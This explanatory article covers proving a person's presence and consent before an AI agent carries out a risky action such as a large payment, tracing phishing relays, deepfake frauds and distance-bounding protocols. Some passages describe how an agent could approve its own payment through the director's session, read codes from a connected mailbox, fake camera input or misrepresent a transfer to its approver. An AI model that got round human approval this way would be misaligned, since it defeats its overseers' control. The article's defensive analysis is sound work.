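# Proving that a person is present before an AI agent carries out a high-stakes instruction

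## What has to be proved, and why codes and faces no longer prove it

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts on other systems as well as answering questions. It may send payments, delete data or change the software a company runs on. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can trick them with planted instructions, so a company may require a human to approve the riskiest actions first. The system that carries out the action (the service) cannot see the person whose consent it needs (the approver). It receives a message over a network, often from the same computer, browser or account that the agent operates (the agent's machine). Someone must decide in advance what kind of message counts as consent.

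Physical evidence can strengthen that message. Proof of presence is evidence that a human physically acted on a device, for example by touching it. Proof of proximity is evidence that a device is within a stated distance of whatever is checking it. Both are older than AI agents. Engineers built them into payment cards, car keys and security keys (small login devices that respond to a touch), and researchers have spent decades finding ways around them, mainly by relaying messages to and from a device that is somewhere else. These proofs are attractive for use with agents because an agent can type a password or pass on a code but can't physically press a button.

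### A payment of $500,000

Suppose an agent that handles a company's invoices submits a $500,000 transfer to the company's payment service, which holds any transfer of that size until the finance director approves it. A minute later, the service receives a message that the director has approved the transfer. Should the service release the money?

That message contains five claims, and most of them can be false while the others are true.

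1. The approval came from the finance director, and not from a colleague, a thief or the agent itself.
2. A living person acted just now. A recording of the director, an approval left over from last month, or a script running under the director's account would make this false.
3. The director's device is nearby, within some stated distance of the machine or terminal that is asking for the approval.
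4. The approval covers this exact payment: this payee, this account, this amount, once. A director who agreed to send $5,000 to a supplier has not agreed to send $500,000 to a stranger. Approval binding is the name used here for the property that an approval is valid only for the action the approver saw and accepted.
5. The director consented freely and understood what the payment was for. Somebody under threat, or deceived about who wants the money, can make every other claim on the list true.

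Evidence for one claim is often mistaken for evidence of another. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose definitions much of the industry borrows, defines authentication in its *Glossary* as proving possession and control of the devices or secrets that belong to an account. This supports the first claim only indirectly, because it concerns the director's devices and secrets rather than the director. The glossary separately defines "authentication intent", which a system confirms by requiring the user to do something, such as pressing a button, so that malware cannot log in unnoticed. The button press is evidence that somebody meant to log in, but not that anyone approved a payment that an agent submits three hours later. Gervais (2026), who writes from the biometrics industry, similarly argues in *What proof of human presence must mean when AI agents ask* that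 verification has to establish that a human is present and also link deliberate approval to a specific action.

### The cryptographic tools

A handful of cryptographic tools recur in every system that tries to support these claims, and the payment can illustrate all of them.

In a challenge-response protocol, the payment service sends the director's device a challenge, the device combines it with a secret it holds, and the service checks the result. The device is the prover, and the service, or whatever checks the result for it, is the verifier. Under NIST's definition, a correct response establishes that the prover possesses and controls the secret. The device never has to send the secret over the network.

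The challenge is normally a nonce, a value that the verifier uses only once. If the service picks a new random number for the $500,000 payment, a recording of the device's answer to last month's payment contains the wrong number and fails the check.

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The device keeps the private key and computes s = Sign(private key; N, payee, $500,000). The service holds only the matching public key, which can check signatures but cannot make them, so a burglar who copies the service's records still cannot approve anything. If anyone changes one digit of the amount, the check fails. NIST states that signatures protect authenticity and integrity but do not prevent replay. Without the nonce N, a signed payment order would pass the check again if it arrived a second time, and the company could pay $1 million.

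A shared-key authentication code, also called a message authentication code (MAC), does a similar job with one key that both sides hold. The device computes t = MAC(shared key; N, payee, $500,000), and the service repeats the calculation and compares the results. The method is fast and suits small, cheap devices. However, the service could have computed t without the director, so in a dispute the code cannot prove which of the two produced the approval.

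A commitment lets a device fix a choice now and reveal it later. To commit to approving a payment, the director's device could pick a long random number r and send H("approve", r), where H is a hash function, a calculation for which nobody can feasibly work back from the output to the input or find a second input that gives the same output. The service cannot yet read the decision, and the device can no longer change it. When the device later reveals "approve" and r, the service recomputes the hash and checks that it matches the one it received. Without the random number, the service could hash both "approve" and "decline" and see which one matched. Some protocols that measure a device's distance depend on commitments to make the device settle part of its answer before the clock starts.

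### Copying

Most approvals today rest on weaker evidence than a signature. The weakest is a secret, such as a password, that the approver must disclose to prove they know it. Typing a password shows only that somebody knows it, so the service cannot distinguish the director from a thief who has learned it. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements* sets a minimum of 15 characters when a password is the only safeguard, which protects against guessing, but it still classes every password as "not phishing-resistant". Phishing uses fake messages or pages to collect such secrets from their owners, and a longer password does not prevent this.

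Criminals can also copy a less familiar credential, the session token. After a successful login, the service gives the browser this secret string, often as a cookie, and the browser attaches it to each later request so that the user need not log in again. Anyone who holds the string is effectively logged in. Changing the password may not end that access. Microsoft's *Inside Tycoon2FA* (2026) describes criminals who kept access to accounts after the owners reset their passwords, because nobody had explicitly revoked the open sessions and tokens.

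An agent poses a problem that the phishing literature does not prepare readers for. An agent working inside the finance director's logged-in browser does not need to steal the session token, because the browser attaches it to everything the agent sends. If a payment service accepts "this request came from the director's session" as approval, the agent can approve its own payment, even with no outsider involved. Accepting a password has the same weakness if the browser has saved it and will fill it in on request.

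### Forwarding

One-time codes were meant to solve the problem of copying. The service sends a short number to the director's phone, or the phone calculates one from a stored secret and the time, and the director types it in. NIST requires codes that a service sends to have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. It also requires a limit on failed attempts, because a six-digit number has only a million possible values. These rules protect well against guessing and replay, but not against a thief who obtains a fresh code and uses it before anyone else does, so NIST classes one-time codes, like passwords, as "not phishing-resistant".

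Criminals have been able to rent this attack through Tycoon 2FA, a subscription service active since at least 2023. It gave customers fake login pages that sat between the victim and the real Microsoft 365 or Google page. iTnews' *Europol and tech firms take down Tycoon 2FA bypass service* repeats the description given by Cloudflare, one of the companies involved in the takedown. The victim typed a password and a code, and Tycoon 2FA passed both to the real site in real time. The site accepted them and returned a session token, which Tycoon 2FA kept. The code worked as its designers intended, because it reached the right site in time and was used only once, but the criminal now had a token that stayed valid for longer than the code.

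According to Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026), Tycoon 2FA accounted for about 62% of all the phishing attempts Microsoft was blocking by mid-2025, including more than 30 million emails in a single month. Microsoft estimates that successful attacks have affected 96,000 distinct victims since 2023, more than 55,000 of them its own customers. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the total at nearly 100,000 organisations, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Authorities pull plug on Tycoon 2FA phishing-as-a-service platform*. It is unclear from the two statements whether the total counts people or organisations, which makes a large difference to the number of accounts involved.

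On March 4, 2026, Microsoft, Europol and their partners announced that they had seized 330 of the service's internet domains. The security company CrowdStrike reported in *Tycoon2FA Phishing-as-a-Service Platform Persists Following Takedown* that daily activity fell to 25% of its earlier level on March 4 and 5, then returned to that level. The criminals kept using the same techniques and had no reason to change them, because the codes their victims typed still worked for whoever submitted them first.

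Codes can also reach the wrong recipient without a fake page. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades or bribes a phone company to move the victim's number to another SIM card, which then receives the victim's codes. NIST advises services to check for a recent SIM change before sending a code by text or call, and it bars sending codes by email. Agents add a new reason for that ban, because many people connect an agent to their mailbox to read and answer messages. If the finance director has done so, the agent can also read any code sent there.

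A prompt with an "Approve" button on the director's phone leaves no code to forward, but attackers who already had a password have got past such prompts by sending them repeatedly until the owner pressed the button to make them stop. NIST no longer accepts designs in which the user compares two numbers and taps to approve, because people tap without comparing. The user must now transfer a secret from one device to the other. This gives better evidence that the person is taking part in the session, but NIST still does not count it as resistant to phishing, since a person can be talked into transferring the secret to the wrong place.

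### Synthesis

When codes looked doubtful, people traditionally phoned the person or, better, saw them on video. Criminals can now fake both. The Singapore Police Force's *Singapore And Hong Kong Police Force Recover Over $670,000 In A Scam* (2025) describes how a finance director in Singapore lost almost exactly the sum in the example this way in March 2025. On March 24, somebody posing as the company's chief financial officer contacted the director on WhatsApp about a confidential restructuring. A supposed lawyer followed up and had the director sign a non-disclosure agreement. The next day, the director joined a Zoom call on which the scammers used deepfakes (AI-generated imitations of real people's faces and voices) to impersonate the chief executive and others. On March 26, the director sent more than US$499,000 to an account the scammers controlled.

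The scammers then asked for another $1.4 million, which exposed the fraud. The director alerted the bank on March 27, and by the following day police in Hong Kong and Singapore had frozen or seized the money. It was saved because the response was quick and because, by luck, the scammers had been greedy enough to ask for more. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Joint Advisory on Scams Involving Digital Manipulation* (2025), issued jointly with the police and the financial regulator, had warned businesses about deepfake scams on March 12, two weeks before the transfer, but this general warning did not prevent it.

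In the best-known precedent, which was larger and ended worse, an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, joined a video call in early 2024 with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues. Fortune (2024) reported that the employee had been suspicious beforehand but set the doubts aside and sent HK$200 million ($25.6 million) in 15 transfers. In Hong Kong Free Press' *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024), a police superintendent says that everyone on the call except the victim was an impersonation, and that the scammers had taken the video and audio from YouTube. Arup said in a statement carried by MyJoyOnline that none of its internal systems had been compromised.

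In both frauds, the right employee was alive and awake and made the payment they meant to make. Of the five claims in the payment message, only informed consent was false. If either company had required a touch on a security key, the employee would very likely have touched it. These cases show that faces and voices on a call are poor evidence of who is giving an instruction, but not that a payment system accepted a false approver. Presence checks are meant to catch false approvers, so vendors who use the Arup case to sell them are citing a different problem.

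A crude way to fool an automated face check is to hold a photograph or mask up to the camera. In what NIST calls an injection attack, the attacker instead feeds forged media directly into the checking software, so no camera is needed. *Virtual camera detection* (2025) explains how this works with remote face recognition. Normally a physical camera films the user, and the system checks the video for fakes before running face recognition. A virtual camera is software that presents itself to the computer as a camera. An attacker can use one to supply wholly synthetic video, or can film their own face with a real camera and have the software swap in the victim's face live, before the checks begin. The paper reports that its method detects such attacks effectively, which is useful when a stranger is logging in from a home computer. This protection is weaker on the agent's machine, because software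 with enough control over the computer can choose what the camera appears to see and can also interfere with a detector running there.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) compiles complaints made during 2025 by victims, mostly in the United States. The category closest to the $500,000 example is business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier to redirect a company's payments.

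| Complaints to the FBI in 2025 | Number | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Business email compromise, all | 24,768 | $3.05 billion |
| Business email compromise with a reported AI element | 135 | $30.3 million |
| Account takeover | about 4,700 | $359.7 million |
| SIM swap | 971 | $17.4 million |
| All crimes with a reported AI element | 22,364 | $893.3 million |

The rows overlap, so they do not add up to a total. On these figures, AI accounts for about 1% of the losses from business email compromise. That share is probably too low, because a complaint enters the AI rows only if the victim's report contains some sign of AI, and a good fake leaves none. The FBI makes the same point about investment scams. Even so, ordinary deception without a cloned voice still causes most of the losses. The average loss in the AI-related email cases was about $224,000, against $123,000 for the category as a whole,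 but with only 135 complaints, a few large losses could account for the gap. The figures cannot show a trend yet because the FBI did not record AI as a category in 2023 or 2024.

### What a private key in hardware changes

Some proofs of approval remain hard to forge. One is a signature made with a private key stored in a security key or a phone's protected chip. Unlike a password, the private key stays inside the chip, which releases only the signature. The director therefore cannot read the key out to a caller or type it into a fake page, and public video does not help anyone reconstruct it. In the US, *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Fenton and colleagues, 2025) replaced NIST's 2017 rules. At the highest of three assurance levels, it requires a phishing-resistant device whose key cannot be exported, together with a second factor such as a PIN or fingerprint.

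Under the guidance, that level provides "very high confidence" that the person logging in controls the device, but not that the person knows about the payment. A valid signature over N, the payee and $500,000 proves that the director's key operated on those values after the service issued N. Any further conclusion, such as whether the director approved the payment, depends on what triggered the signature.

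If a chip needs only a request from the agent's machine to sign, the agent can obtain the director's genuine signature without the director's involvement. Requiring a touch prevents this, but it doesn't show who touched the device unless the device also checks a PIN or a fingerprint.

A valid signature also doesn't prove that the director's device is nearby. The service's challenge and the device's answer are both strings of bits, so someone in another country can forward the challenge to the device and the answer back to the service, much as Tycoon 2FA forwarded codes, and the signature will still verify. Some protocols stop the device from answering the wrong website, which defeats the ordinary fake page. But showing that the device is in the room requires a measurement of distance, which a signature alone doesn't contain.

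The key may also sign something other than what the director reads on the screen. The device signs the values that the computer sends to it, and on many devices the director has no way to compare those values with what the screen shows. If the agent's machine shows a $5,000 invoice from a familiar supplier but sends the device the details of a $500,000 transfer, a director who touches the device to approve the invoice will produce a valid signature for the transfer.

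## Relayed chess, mafia fraud and the first timed protocol, 1976 to 1993

The mathematician John Conway described the principle behind relay attacks in 1976, in a puzzle about chess. A relay attack passes messages between a distant prover and a verifier so that the prover seems to be near. In Conway's puzzle, a little girl has to hold her own against a grandmaster at postal chess. She plays two grandmasters at once, Black against the first and White against the second. She posts the first grandmaster's opening move to the second as her own, posts the second's reply back to the first, and carries on until the games end. The grandmasters are in effect playing each other, so she will either win one game or draw both (Avoine, Mauw and Trujillo-Rasua, 2015, *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols*).

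Conway's *On Numbers and Games* also contains a formal relative of the trick, which Phillips sets out in *Playing Several Games at Once*. Two players play the same game on two boards, with their roles swapped on the second, and at each turn a player chooses which board to move on. The first player who cannot move loses. Whoever moves second can always win, without any skill, by copying the opponent's last move onto the other board, because the copier then always has a legal move.

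### The restaurant and the jeweller

In the mid-1980s, the cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir designed a way to prove identity without revealing anything a thief could reuse. Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio describe the basic version in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*. The organisation that issues the cards publishes a large number n, the product of two secret primes, and derives a public number m from the cardholder's name, address and physical description. It then gives the cardholder, Alice, a secret square root of m modulo n, which is a number whose square leaves the remainder m when divided by n. Nobody can feasibly calculate this root without knowing the primes. Alice follows four steps to show a verifier, Bob, that she has it.

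1. Alice picks a random number r and sends t, the remainder of r² after division by n.
2. Bob sends back a random bit, 0 or 1.
3. If the bit is 0, Alice sends r. If it is 1, she sends r multiplied by her secret root, again modulo n.
4. Bob squares what he receives and compares it with t (if his bit was 0) or with t × m (if it was 1).

In a small example, n = 77, m = 23 and the secret root is 10. Alice picks r = 5 and sends 25. If Bob's bit is 1, she replies with 50. Both 50² and 25 × 23 leave a remainder of 36 when divided by 77, so the check passes. An impostor without the root can prepare numbers that pass if he correctly guesses Bob's bit in advance. He will guess right half the time, so Alice and Bob repeat the steps until a run of lucky guesses becomes implausible. Bob is convinced but learns nothing that would help him pose as Alice. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.

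Shamir told the New York Times in February 1987 that he could use the scheme at "a Mafia-owned store a million successive times" without the owners being able to impersonate him. Desmedt and colleagues responded by describing a fraud that they named "mafia fraud" after his remark.

A customer at a mafia-owned restaurant is about to pay with an identity card of this kind. The owner alerts an accomplice over a secret radio link, and the accomplice, who is in a jeweller's shop with a fake card, chooses a diamond. The jeweller's equipment sends a challenge to the fake card, which relays it to the restaurant, where the owner's equipment passes it to the customer's genuine card. The answer returns the same way, so the jeweller believes the accomplice is the customer, while the customer believes they are paying for dinner. This relay attack on an honest prover and an honest verifier is called mafia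 fraud.

Shamir was partly right, because the restaurant owner never learns the secret root and could not pose as the customer the next day. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) notes that the answers are useless once the exchange is over, so the thieves have to forward them in real time. They also have to get the customer to the till while the accomplice is at the counter, which is easier if the customer keeps coming back, like Shamir's imagined shopper.

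Better cryptography doesn't help, because the jeweller's equipment checks only the contents of the messages it receives. A perfect relay delivers exactly the messages that the genuine card would have sent from the counter, so any calculation on those contents gives the same result whether or not the card is there. To detect the relay, the verifier needs evidence that depends on where the card is.

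Many people suggested mutual identification, in which the shop also proves its identity to the card. Bengio and colleagues rejected this because the thieves can forward messages in both directions. The card would correctly identify the jeweller, but the customer, sitting in a restaurant, would notice the fraud only if the card could display the jeweller's name and the customer read it.

### Boxes, addresses and clocks

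Bengio and colleagues first worked out a physical remedy. The customer hands over the card, and the shopkeeper shuts it inside a reader that acts as a Faraday cage, an enclosure that blocks radio waves. The shopkeeper opens the door after the card and reader have run the protocol. A dishonest restaurant gains nothing by using an unshielded reader, because the accomplice's fake card is locked inside the jeweller's genuine cage and cannot receive the answers.

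The argument is sound, but the equipment is awkward to use. Ultrasound might get through a cage that stops radio, so the enclosure has to block or detect every known means of communication. Customers should test the card they get back in case the shop has swapped it, and the shopkeeper should check the reader in case a rigged card has damaged it. The remedy also makes it much easier to send hidden messages through the protocol, since a card can encode information in its supposedly random numbers. A jeweller could perhaps accept these drawbacks, but the remedy would not suit a phone that has to stay connected to approve a payment.

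Another early proposal was for the card to include its location in what it signs. In the fraud above, the customer's honest card would sign the restaurant's address, and the jeweller would see that it was wrong. This avoids the problem of identical messages, because the contents now depend on where the card is. But the card has to get its location from somewhere, and an attacker who can feed it a false position doesn't need to break the cryptography. A dishonest owner who controls the device can also make it sign any address.

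In 1990, Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt turned to timing. A forwarded message has farther to travel than a direct one, and nothing travels faster than light. If a verifier records when it sends a challenge and when the answer arrives, it can calculate the greatest distance at which the prover could be. Avoine and colleagues give the formula

d = c × (t_m − t_d) / 2

where c is the speed of light, t_m is the measured round trip and t_d is the time the prover spends working out its answer. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Light covers about 30 cm in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so each nanosecond of the round trip corresponds to 15 cm of distance.

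A signal takes 20 nanoseconds to reach a card three metres away and return. If the card needs 100 nanoseconds to answer, the verifier measures 120, subtracts 100 and correctly calculates a distance of three metres. But if an attacker makes the card answer in 10 nanoseconds, it can be 16.5 metres away and still produce a total of 120. The verifier still subtracts 100, so it places the card at three metres. Avoine and colleagues warn that overclocking a prover's device in this way is a real possibility when the protocol requires heavy calculations during the timed period.

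The objection to timing whole messages is that computing time varies. Suppose a card takes ten milliseconds to compute a signature, and the time varies by 1% from one signature to the next. That variation is a tenth of a millisecond, which at 15 cm per nanosecond amounts to 15 kilometres. The verifier would have to allow for it, and would therefore fail to detect a relay across a city.

### Timing one bit at a time

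At the Eurocrypt conference in 1993, Stefan Brands and David Chaum presented a protocol that moves the heavy calculation out of the timed part. They called the technique distance bounding, because it sets an upper limit on how far the prover can be from the verifier. In the simplest version, the verifier prepares k random challenge bits and the prover prepares k random reply bits. They then proceed as follows.

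1. The verifier sends its first challenge bit and starts a clock.
2. As soon as the bit arrives, the prover sends its first reply bit, and the verifier stops the clock.
3. They do the same for each of the remaining bits, until the verifier has timed k exchanges.
4. The prover signs all 2k bits, challenges and replies together, and sends the signature. Nobody times this step.
5. The verifier converts the longest of the k delays into a distance. It accepts if that distance is within the limit and the signature matches its own record of the bits.

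The verifier uses the longest delay so that every reply has to arrive in time. With an average, an attacker could make up for a few slow rounds with quick ones.

If the restaurant is three kilometres from the jeweller, forwarding a challenge to the customer's card and bringing the reply back takes at least 20,000 nanoseconds, compared with 20 for a card three metres away. The thieves cannot get below this minimum by routing the signal differently. Aparicio-Sánchez, Escobar and colleagues, who built an automated tool for checking protocols of this kind, derive this from the triangle inequality in *Protocol Analysis with Time* (2020). The path from the jeweller to the accomplice to the card is never shorter than the straight line from the jeweller to the card, so if a signal along the straight line would exceed the time limit, the relay would too.

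The accomplice therefore has to reply before the customer's card can answer the jeweller's challenge. The accomplice can make up a reply bit, but the card later signs its own reply, which matches the invented one half the time. Alternatively, the thieves can guess the jeweller's challenge, send the guess to the card early and have its reply ready. That reply is genuine and on time, but the card signs the guessed challenge, which is also right half the time. If the thieves guess 1, 0, 0 and the jeweller sends 1, 0, 1, all three replies pass the timing test, but the signature fails because the third challenge differs.

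Whichever method they choose, the thieves must guess once in each round, and a single wrong guess makes the signature invalid. Their probability of getting through all k rounds is therefore at most 1/2^k. This bound assumes that they cannot forge the signature. The protocol requires the signature because otherwise anyone near the jeweller could pass by sending k random bits.

### A prover who replies too soon

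This version protects two honest parties from an outsider, but it doesn't protect the verifier from a dishonest prover. The reply bits don't depend on the challenges, so a distant prover can send each reply before the challenge arrives, timing it to reach the verifier just after the clock starts. The prover then receives the challenges and signs the correct 2k bits, so the fraud succeeds however many rounds are run.

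Brands and Chaum were the first to describe distance fraud, in which a dishonest prover acting alone pretends to be nearer than it is. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* (2014) points out that this fraud comes from the distance measurement introduced to stop mafia fraud. Provers had no reason to lie about their distance in this way until verifiers relied on it.

Brands and Chaum repaired the protocol by making each reply depend on the challenge. Before the timed part begins, the prover chooses k secret bits and sends the verifier a commitment to them, which fixes the bits without revealing them. In each round, the prover replies with the exclusive-or of the challenge bit and the matching secret bit, which is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. With secret bits 1, 0, 1 and challenges 1, 1, 0, the replies are 0, 1, 1. Afterwards, the prover opens the commitment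 and signs the 2k challenge and reply bits as before, and the verifier checks every reply against the secret bits.

A prover who wants to send a reply early now has to guess the challenge, and will be wrong half the time. Without the commitment, the prover could send any reply early, wait for the challenge, and then claim whichever secret bit makes the sum come out right. The commitment prevents this by making the prover choose the secret bits before seeing any challenge.

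The signature is still necessary. Thieves can send an honest card a guessed challenge early and work out its secret bit from the reply, since exclusive-or is easy to undo. They can then answer the jeweller's real challenge correctly and on time. They fail only because the card signs the challenges it actually received.

With both parts in place, mafia fraud and distance fraud each succeed with probability at most 1/2^k. Avoine and colleagues describe this as the best any protocol with k one-bit exchanges can achieve, because an attacker can always answer at random and relay everything else. The simpler protocol that Gerhard Hancke and Markus Kuhn published in 2005 offers less protection.

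| Rounds (k) | Chance that one attempt succeeds |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 |
| 20 | 1 in 1,048,576 |
| 30 | about 1 in 1.1 billion |
| 40 | about 1 in 1.1 trillion |

Twenty rounds are ample for one visit to the restaurant, but over Shamir's million visits they would give the restaurant a 61% chance of at least one successful fraud. Forty rounds reduce that chance to about one in a million. Each extra round adds only one bit in each direction, and the verifier can also block a card after a few failures.

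Extra rounds do not make the distance measurement more accurate, however. Its accuracy depends on how precisely the verifier knows the prover's processing time, which makes the protocol difficult to build. Exclusive-or is about the simplest calculation a circuit can do, but a conventional radio takes orders of magnitude longer than a nanosecond to receive a bit, process it and send one back. Avoine and colleagues also stress that distance bounding detects unexpected delays, not relays themselves. A verifier that allows 100 nanoseconds more than the prover needs leaves room for a relay over an extra 15 metres, which would be enough to reach from a shop counter to somebody in the street outside.

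### A key within range

When the protocol succeeds, the verifier has good evidence that something able to answer for a particular key is within the limit, but does not know who is holding it. Desmedt and colleagues had already illustrated this with an example in which Alice rents her electronic passport to Brigitte, who enters a foreign country as Alice and passes every border check. Alice can then commit a crime at home and use the official records as her alibi, though she risks Brigitte committing one in her name. Timing the passport's responses at the border would not have exposed the rental, because the passport was really there.

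Theft has the same effect as renting. Bengio and colleagues quote the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons, who said that such a system "is identifying the key rather than the individual". They suggest making the card require a PIN, but add that a clever thief could swap the card for a fake that transmits the PIN when the victim enters it. They also argue that if a verifier could check a person's physical description with perfect accuracy, the person could walk up and say "Hi! I am A", and the elaborate proof would be unnecessary.

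In the $500,000 payment, distance bounding could therefore support the claim that the finance director's device is near the terminal requesting approval. It wouldn't show that the director is there, because a device that answers without a touch will pass every round even if it has been left overnight in a desk drawer beside the terminal. It also doesn't provide approval binding, since the 2k signed bits contain neither the payee nor the amount.

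Aparicio-Sánchez and colleagues show that the repaired protocol allows distance hijacking, because it does not ensure that the device that replies holds the key that signs. An honest prover near the verifier carries out the timed exchange, while a distant attacker listens and then supplies the final signature with the attacker's own key. The verifier concludes that the attacker is nearby. For example, an employee at home could appear to be in the server room because a colleague was working there. The 1/2^k limit on distance fraud still holds, since it applies to a dishonest prover acting alone.

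The protocol also does not stop an owner who wants to help an impostor. A distant owner can give an accomplice the secret bits beforehand and sign the transcript afterwards, without handing over the key. The accomplice can then reply correctly and on time in every round. Brands and Chaum left this attack, called terrorist fraud, as an open problem.

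## Cheap tokens and dishonest provers, 2005 to 2018

Brands and Chaum's protocol ends with a signature, which is hard for a contactless card to compute. Most such cards have no battery and draw their power, and usually their clock signal, from the reader's radio field. Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, designed a protocol that a card of this kind could run. (RFID, or radio-frequency identification, covers contactless cards and simpler tags.) All the cryptography happens before the timed part, and nothing has to follow it.

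The card and the reader share a secret key K and a pseudorandom function h, whose output looks random to anyone without the key.

1. The verifier sends the card a nonce N.
2. Both sides compute h(K, N), which gives 2n bits, and split the result into two strings of n bits, R⁰ and R¹. The card may need several milliseconds, but nobody is timing it yet.
3. The verifier sends a random challenge bit and starts its clock. If the bit is 0, the card replies with the first bit of R⁰. If it is 1, the card replies with the first bit of R¹. The card erases the bit it did not send.
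4. They do the same for each later position, n rounds in all. The verifier has computed the same two strings, so it can check every reply. It accepts if all n are correct and on time.

If R⁰ is 1100 and R¹ is 1010, the challenges 0, 1, 1, 0 produce the replies 1, 0, 1, 0, which reveal four of the card's eight bits. The circuit that picks between two stored bits needs only a few gate delays and no clock signal, so an attacker cannot make this step faster by speeding up the card's clock.

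### Three chances in four

The thieves in the restaurant and the jeweller's shop do better against this protocol than against Brands and Chaum's. They forward the jeweller's nonce to the customer's card, then question the card before the jeweller's challenges arrive, guessing each one. Half the time the guess is right, and they already hold the correct reply. When the guess is wrong, the card has given them a bit from the other string and erased the one they need. They can still reply at random, and will be right half the time. Their chance in each round is therefore

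1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 3/4

and their chance of surviving n rounds is (3/4)^n. In Brands and Chaum's protocol the final signature exposes a wrong guess even if the reply happened to be correct. Here nothing does.

Under Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the thieves have one chance in 315 of succeeding after 20 rounds, compared with about one in a million under the older protocol. Matching the earlier level takes 49 rounds. Hancke and Kuhn thought this worthwhile, since an extra round adds only one bit each way and a signature requires far more work. On a noisy radio channel the older protocol becomes slower still, because the card must resend all the timed bits over a slow, reliable link before the reader can check the signature.

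The calculation assumes that the thieves can query the card only once per nonce. If they could query it twice, with opposite challenges, they would have both strings. Hancke and Kuhn expected the card to detect attempts to run it at double speed, partly because a tuned antenna already filters out a carrier signal so far from its normal frequency. If a designer cannot rely on that, the card contributes its own nonce so that no two runs produce the same strings.

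A dishonest owner acting alone also has a three-in-four chance of succeeding in each round. The owner knows both strings in advance, and they contain the same bit in about half the positions. In those positions the owner can send the reply early without knowing the challenge, and in the rest the owner has to guess. No commitment is necessary, because the key and the nonce have already fixed the strings.

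Another drawback of the saving is that the reader could have produced every reply itself, as with any shared-key code. A log of correct replies therefore would not settle a dispute over whether the finance director had been near the payment terminal.

### What noise costs

Radio links corrupt bits, and a verifier that insists on n perfect replies will turn away honest cards. It has to tolerate some number x of wrong replies, which helps the thieves too. Their chance of passing becomes

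P = Σ (i = 0 to x) C(n, i) × (1/4)^i × (3/4)^(n−i)

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n replies are wrong. With four rounds and no errors allowed, the thieves pass with probability (3/4)⁴ = 81/256, or 32%. Allowing one error adds 4 × (1/4) × (3/4)³ = 108/256. The total is 189/256, or 74%.

Longer runs follow the same pattern. The table shows the formula's results for a link where noise spoils each round independently with 5% probability.

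| Rounds | Errors allowed | Thieves pass | A genuine card passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | 0 | 1 time in 1.3 million | 8% |
| 49 | 2 | 1 time in 8,900 | 55% |
| 84 | 9 | 1 time in 1,100 | 99.1% |
| 160 | 15 | 1 time in 2.2 million | 99.3% |

Noise doesn't ruin the protocol, then, but on this link it more than triples the number of rounds needed for one-in-a-million security.

Several later designs reduce the thieves' chance of success towards 1/2 without bringing back the signature. Each reply depends on the current and earlier challenges, so thieves who guess one challenge wrongly can no longer be sure of the later replies. But an honest card that receives one challenge incorrectly may also get later replies wrong. *Distance-bounding facing both mafia and distance frauds* offers a design simple enough that the verifier can identify, with high accuracy, which rounds the noise affected and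 check the later replies accordingly.

### A kilometre of uncertainty

Besides the card's processing time, the precision of the distance measurement depends on bandwidth, the width of the band of frequencies a signal occupies. A signal with bandwidth B cannot change much faster than B times a second, so the receiver cannot say much more precisely than 1/B when a bit arrived. Light travels c/B in that time, and Hancke and Kuhn give this as the approximate resolution:

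r ≈ c / B

Contactless cards commonly follow a standard called ISO 14443, under which data occupies a bandwidth of about 300 kHz. Dividing the speed of light, 300,000 km per second, by that bandwidth gives a distance resolution of about one kilometre. The 13.56 MHz carrier wave does not improve this, because the timing information lies in the changes to the wave. Resolving 10 cm takes a bandwidth of about 3 GHz. Hancke and Kuhn therefore proposed sending the timed bits as ultra-wideband pulses and everything else over the ordinary link. Carmakers and phone makers later adopted ultra-wideband radio.

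Thieves could relay messages over a kilometre even though the card only works within about 10 cm of a reader, because that limit doesn't apply to the equipment they place beside the card and the reader. A verifier that times replies over the ordinary link can catch a slow relay, such as one that passes through two phones and a mobile network, but it will miss a fast one across a street.

An application also cannot fix this by recording when messages arrive. Before a message reaches the application, the layers beneath it synchronise, decode, check and perhaps request it again, and each step makes the recorded arrival time less precise. The radio hardware therefore has to do the timing.

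Neither sound nor signal strength reliably proves that a card is nearby. Sound travels about a million times more slowly than light, so cheap clocks can time it accurately enough, but thieves can relay the message between their two devices by radio and gain far more time than they need. Signal strength fails because a stronger transmitter makes a distant card look close.

### Help from a friend

As Hancke and Kuhn say, all this assumes that a cheating prover has no accomplice near the verifier. With an accomplice, their protocol fails completely, because the distant owner can compute R⁰ and R¹ and send both to the accomplice, who then answers every challenge correctly and on time. The next session has a new nonce and new strings, so the accomplice cannot use the old ones to pose as the owner again.

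This is terrorist fraud, and the last condition is part of its definition. Avoine, Bingöl and colleagues, in *A Framework for Analyzing RFID Distance Bounding Protocols*, require that the owner's help give the accomplice no advantage in later attacks. Without that condition, no protocol could prevent this fraud, because the owner can always give the accomplice the key, and a verifier cannot distinguish two parties who hold the same key.

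One example of a dishonest prover is a person under home confinement. A court orders them to stay at home and wear an ankle bracelet that only the authorities can remove, and a monitoring unit in the house checks that the bracelet is near. The wearer goes out while a friend sits beside the unit and answers its signals in place of the bracelet. In an office, the equivalent might be a finance director who must approve large payments on site but would rather work from home, and asks an assistant to keep a helper device by the terminal. The proof of proximity would then be false, even though nobody is trying to rob the company.

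### Making help expensive

A verifier cannot prevent the owner from talking to an accomplice. Designers instead tried to ensure that any help useful to the accomplice would also reveal the owner's long-term key. They assumed that most people would let a friend pose as them for an evening but would not give that friend permanent control of their identity.

The usual method ties the two strings together. The card derives a fresh temporary string a for the session and sets

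Z⁰ = a and Z¹ = a ⊕ x

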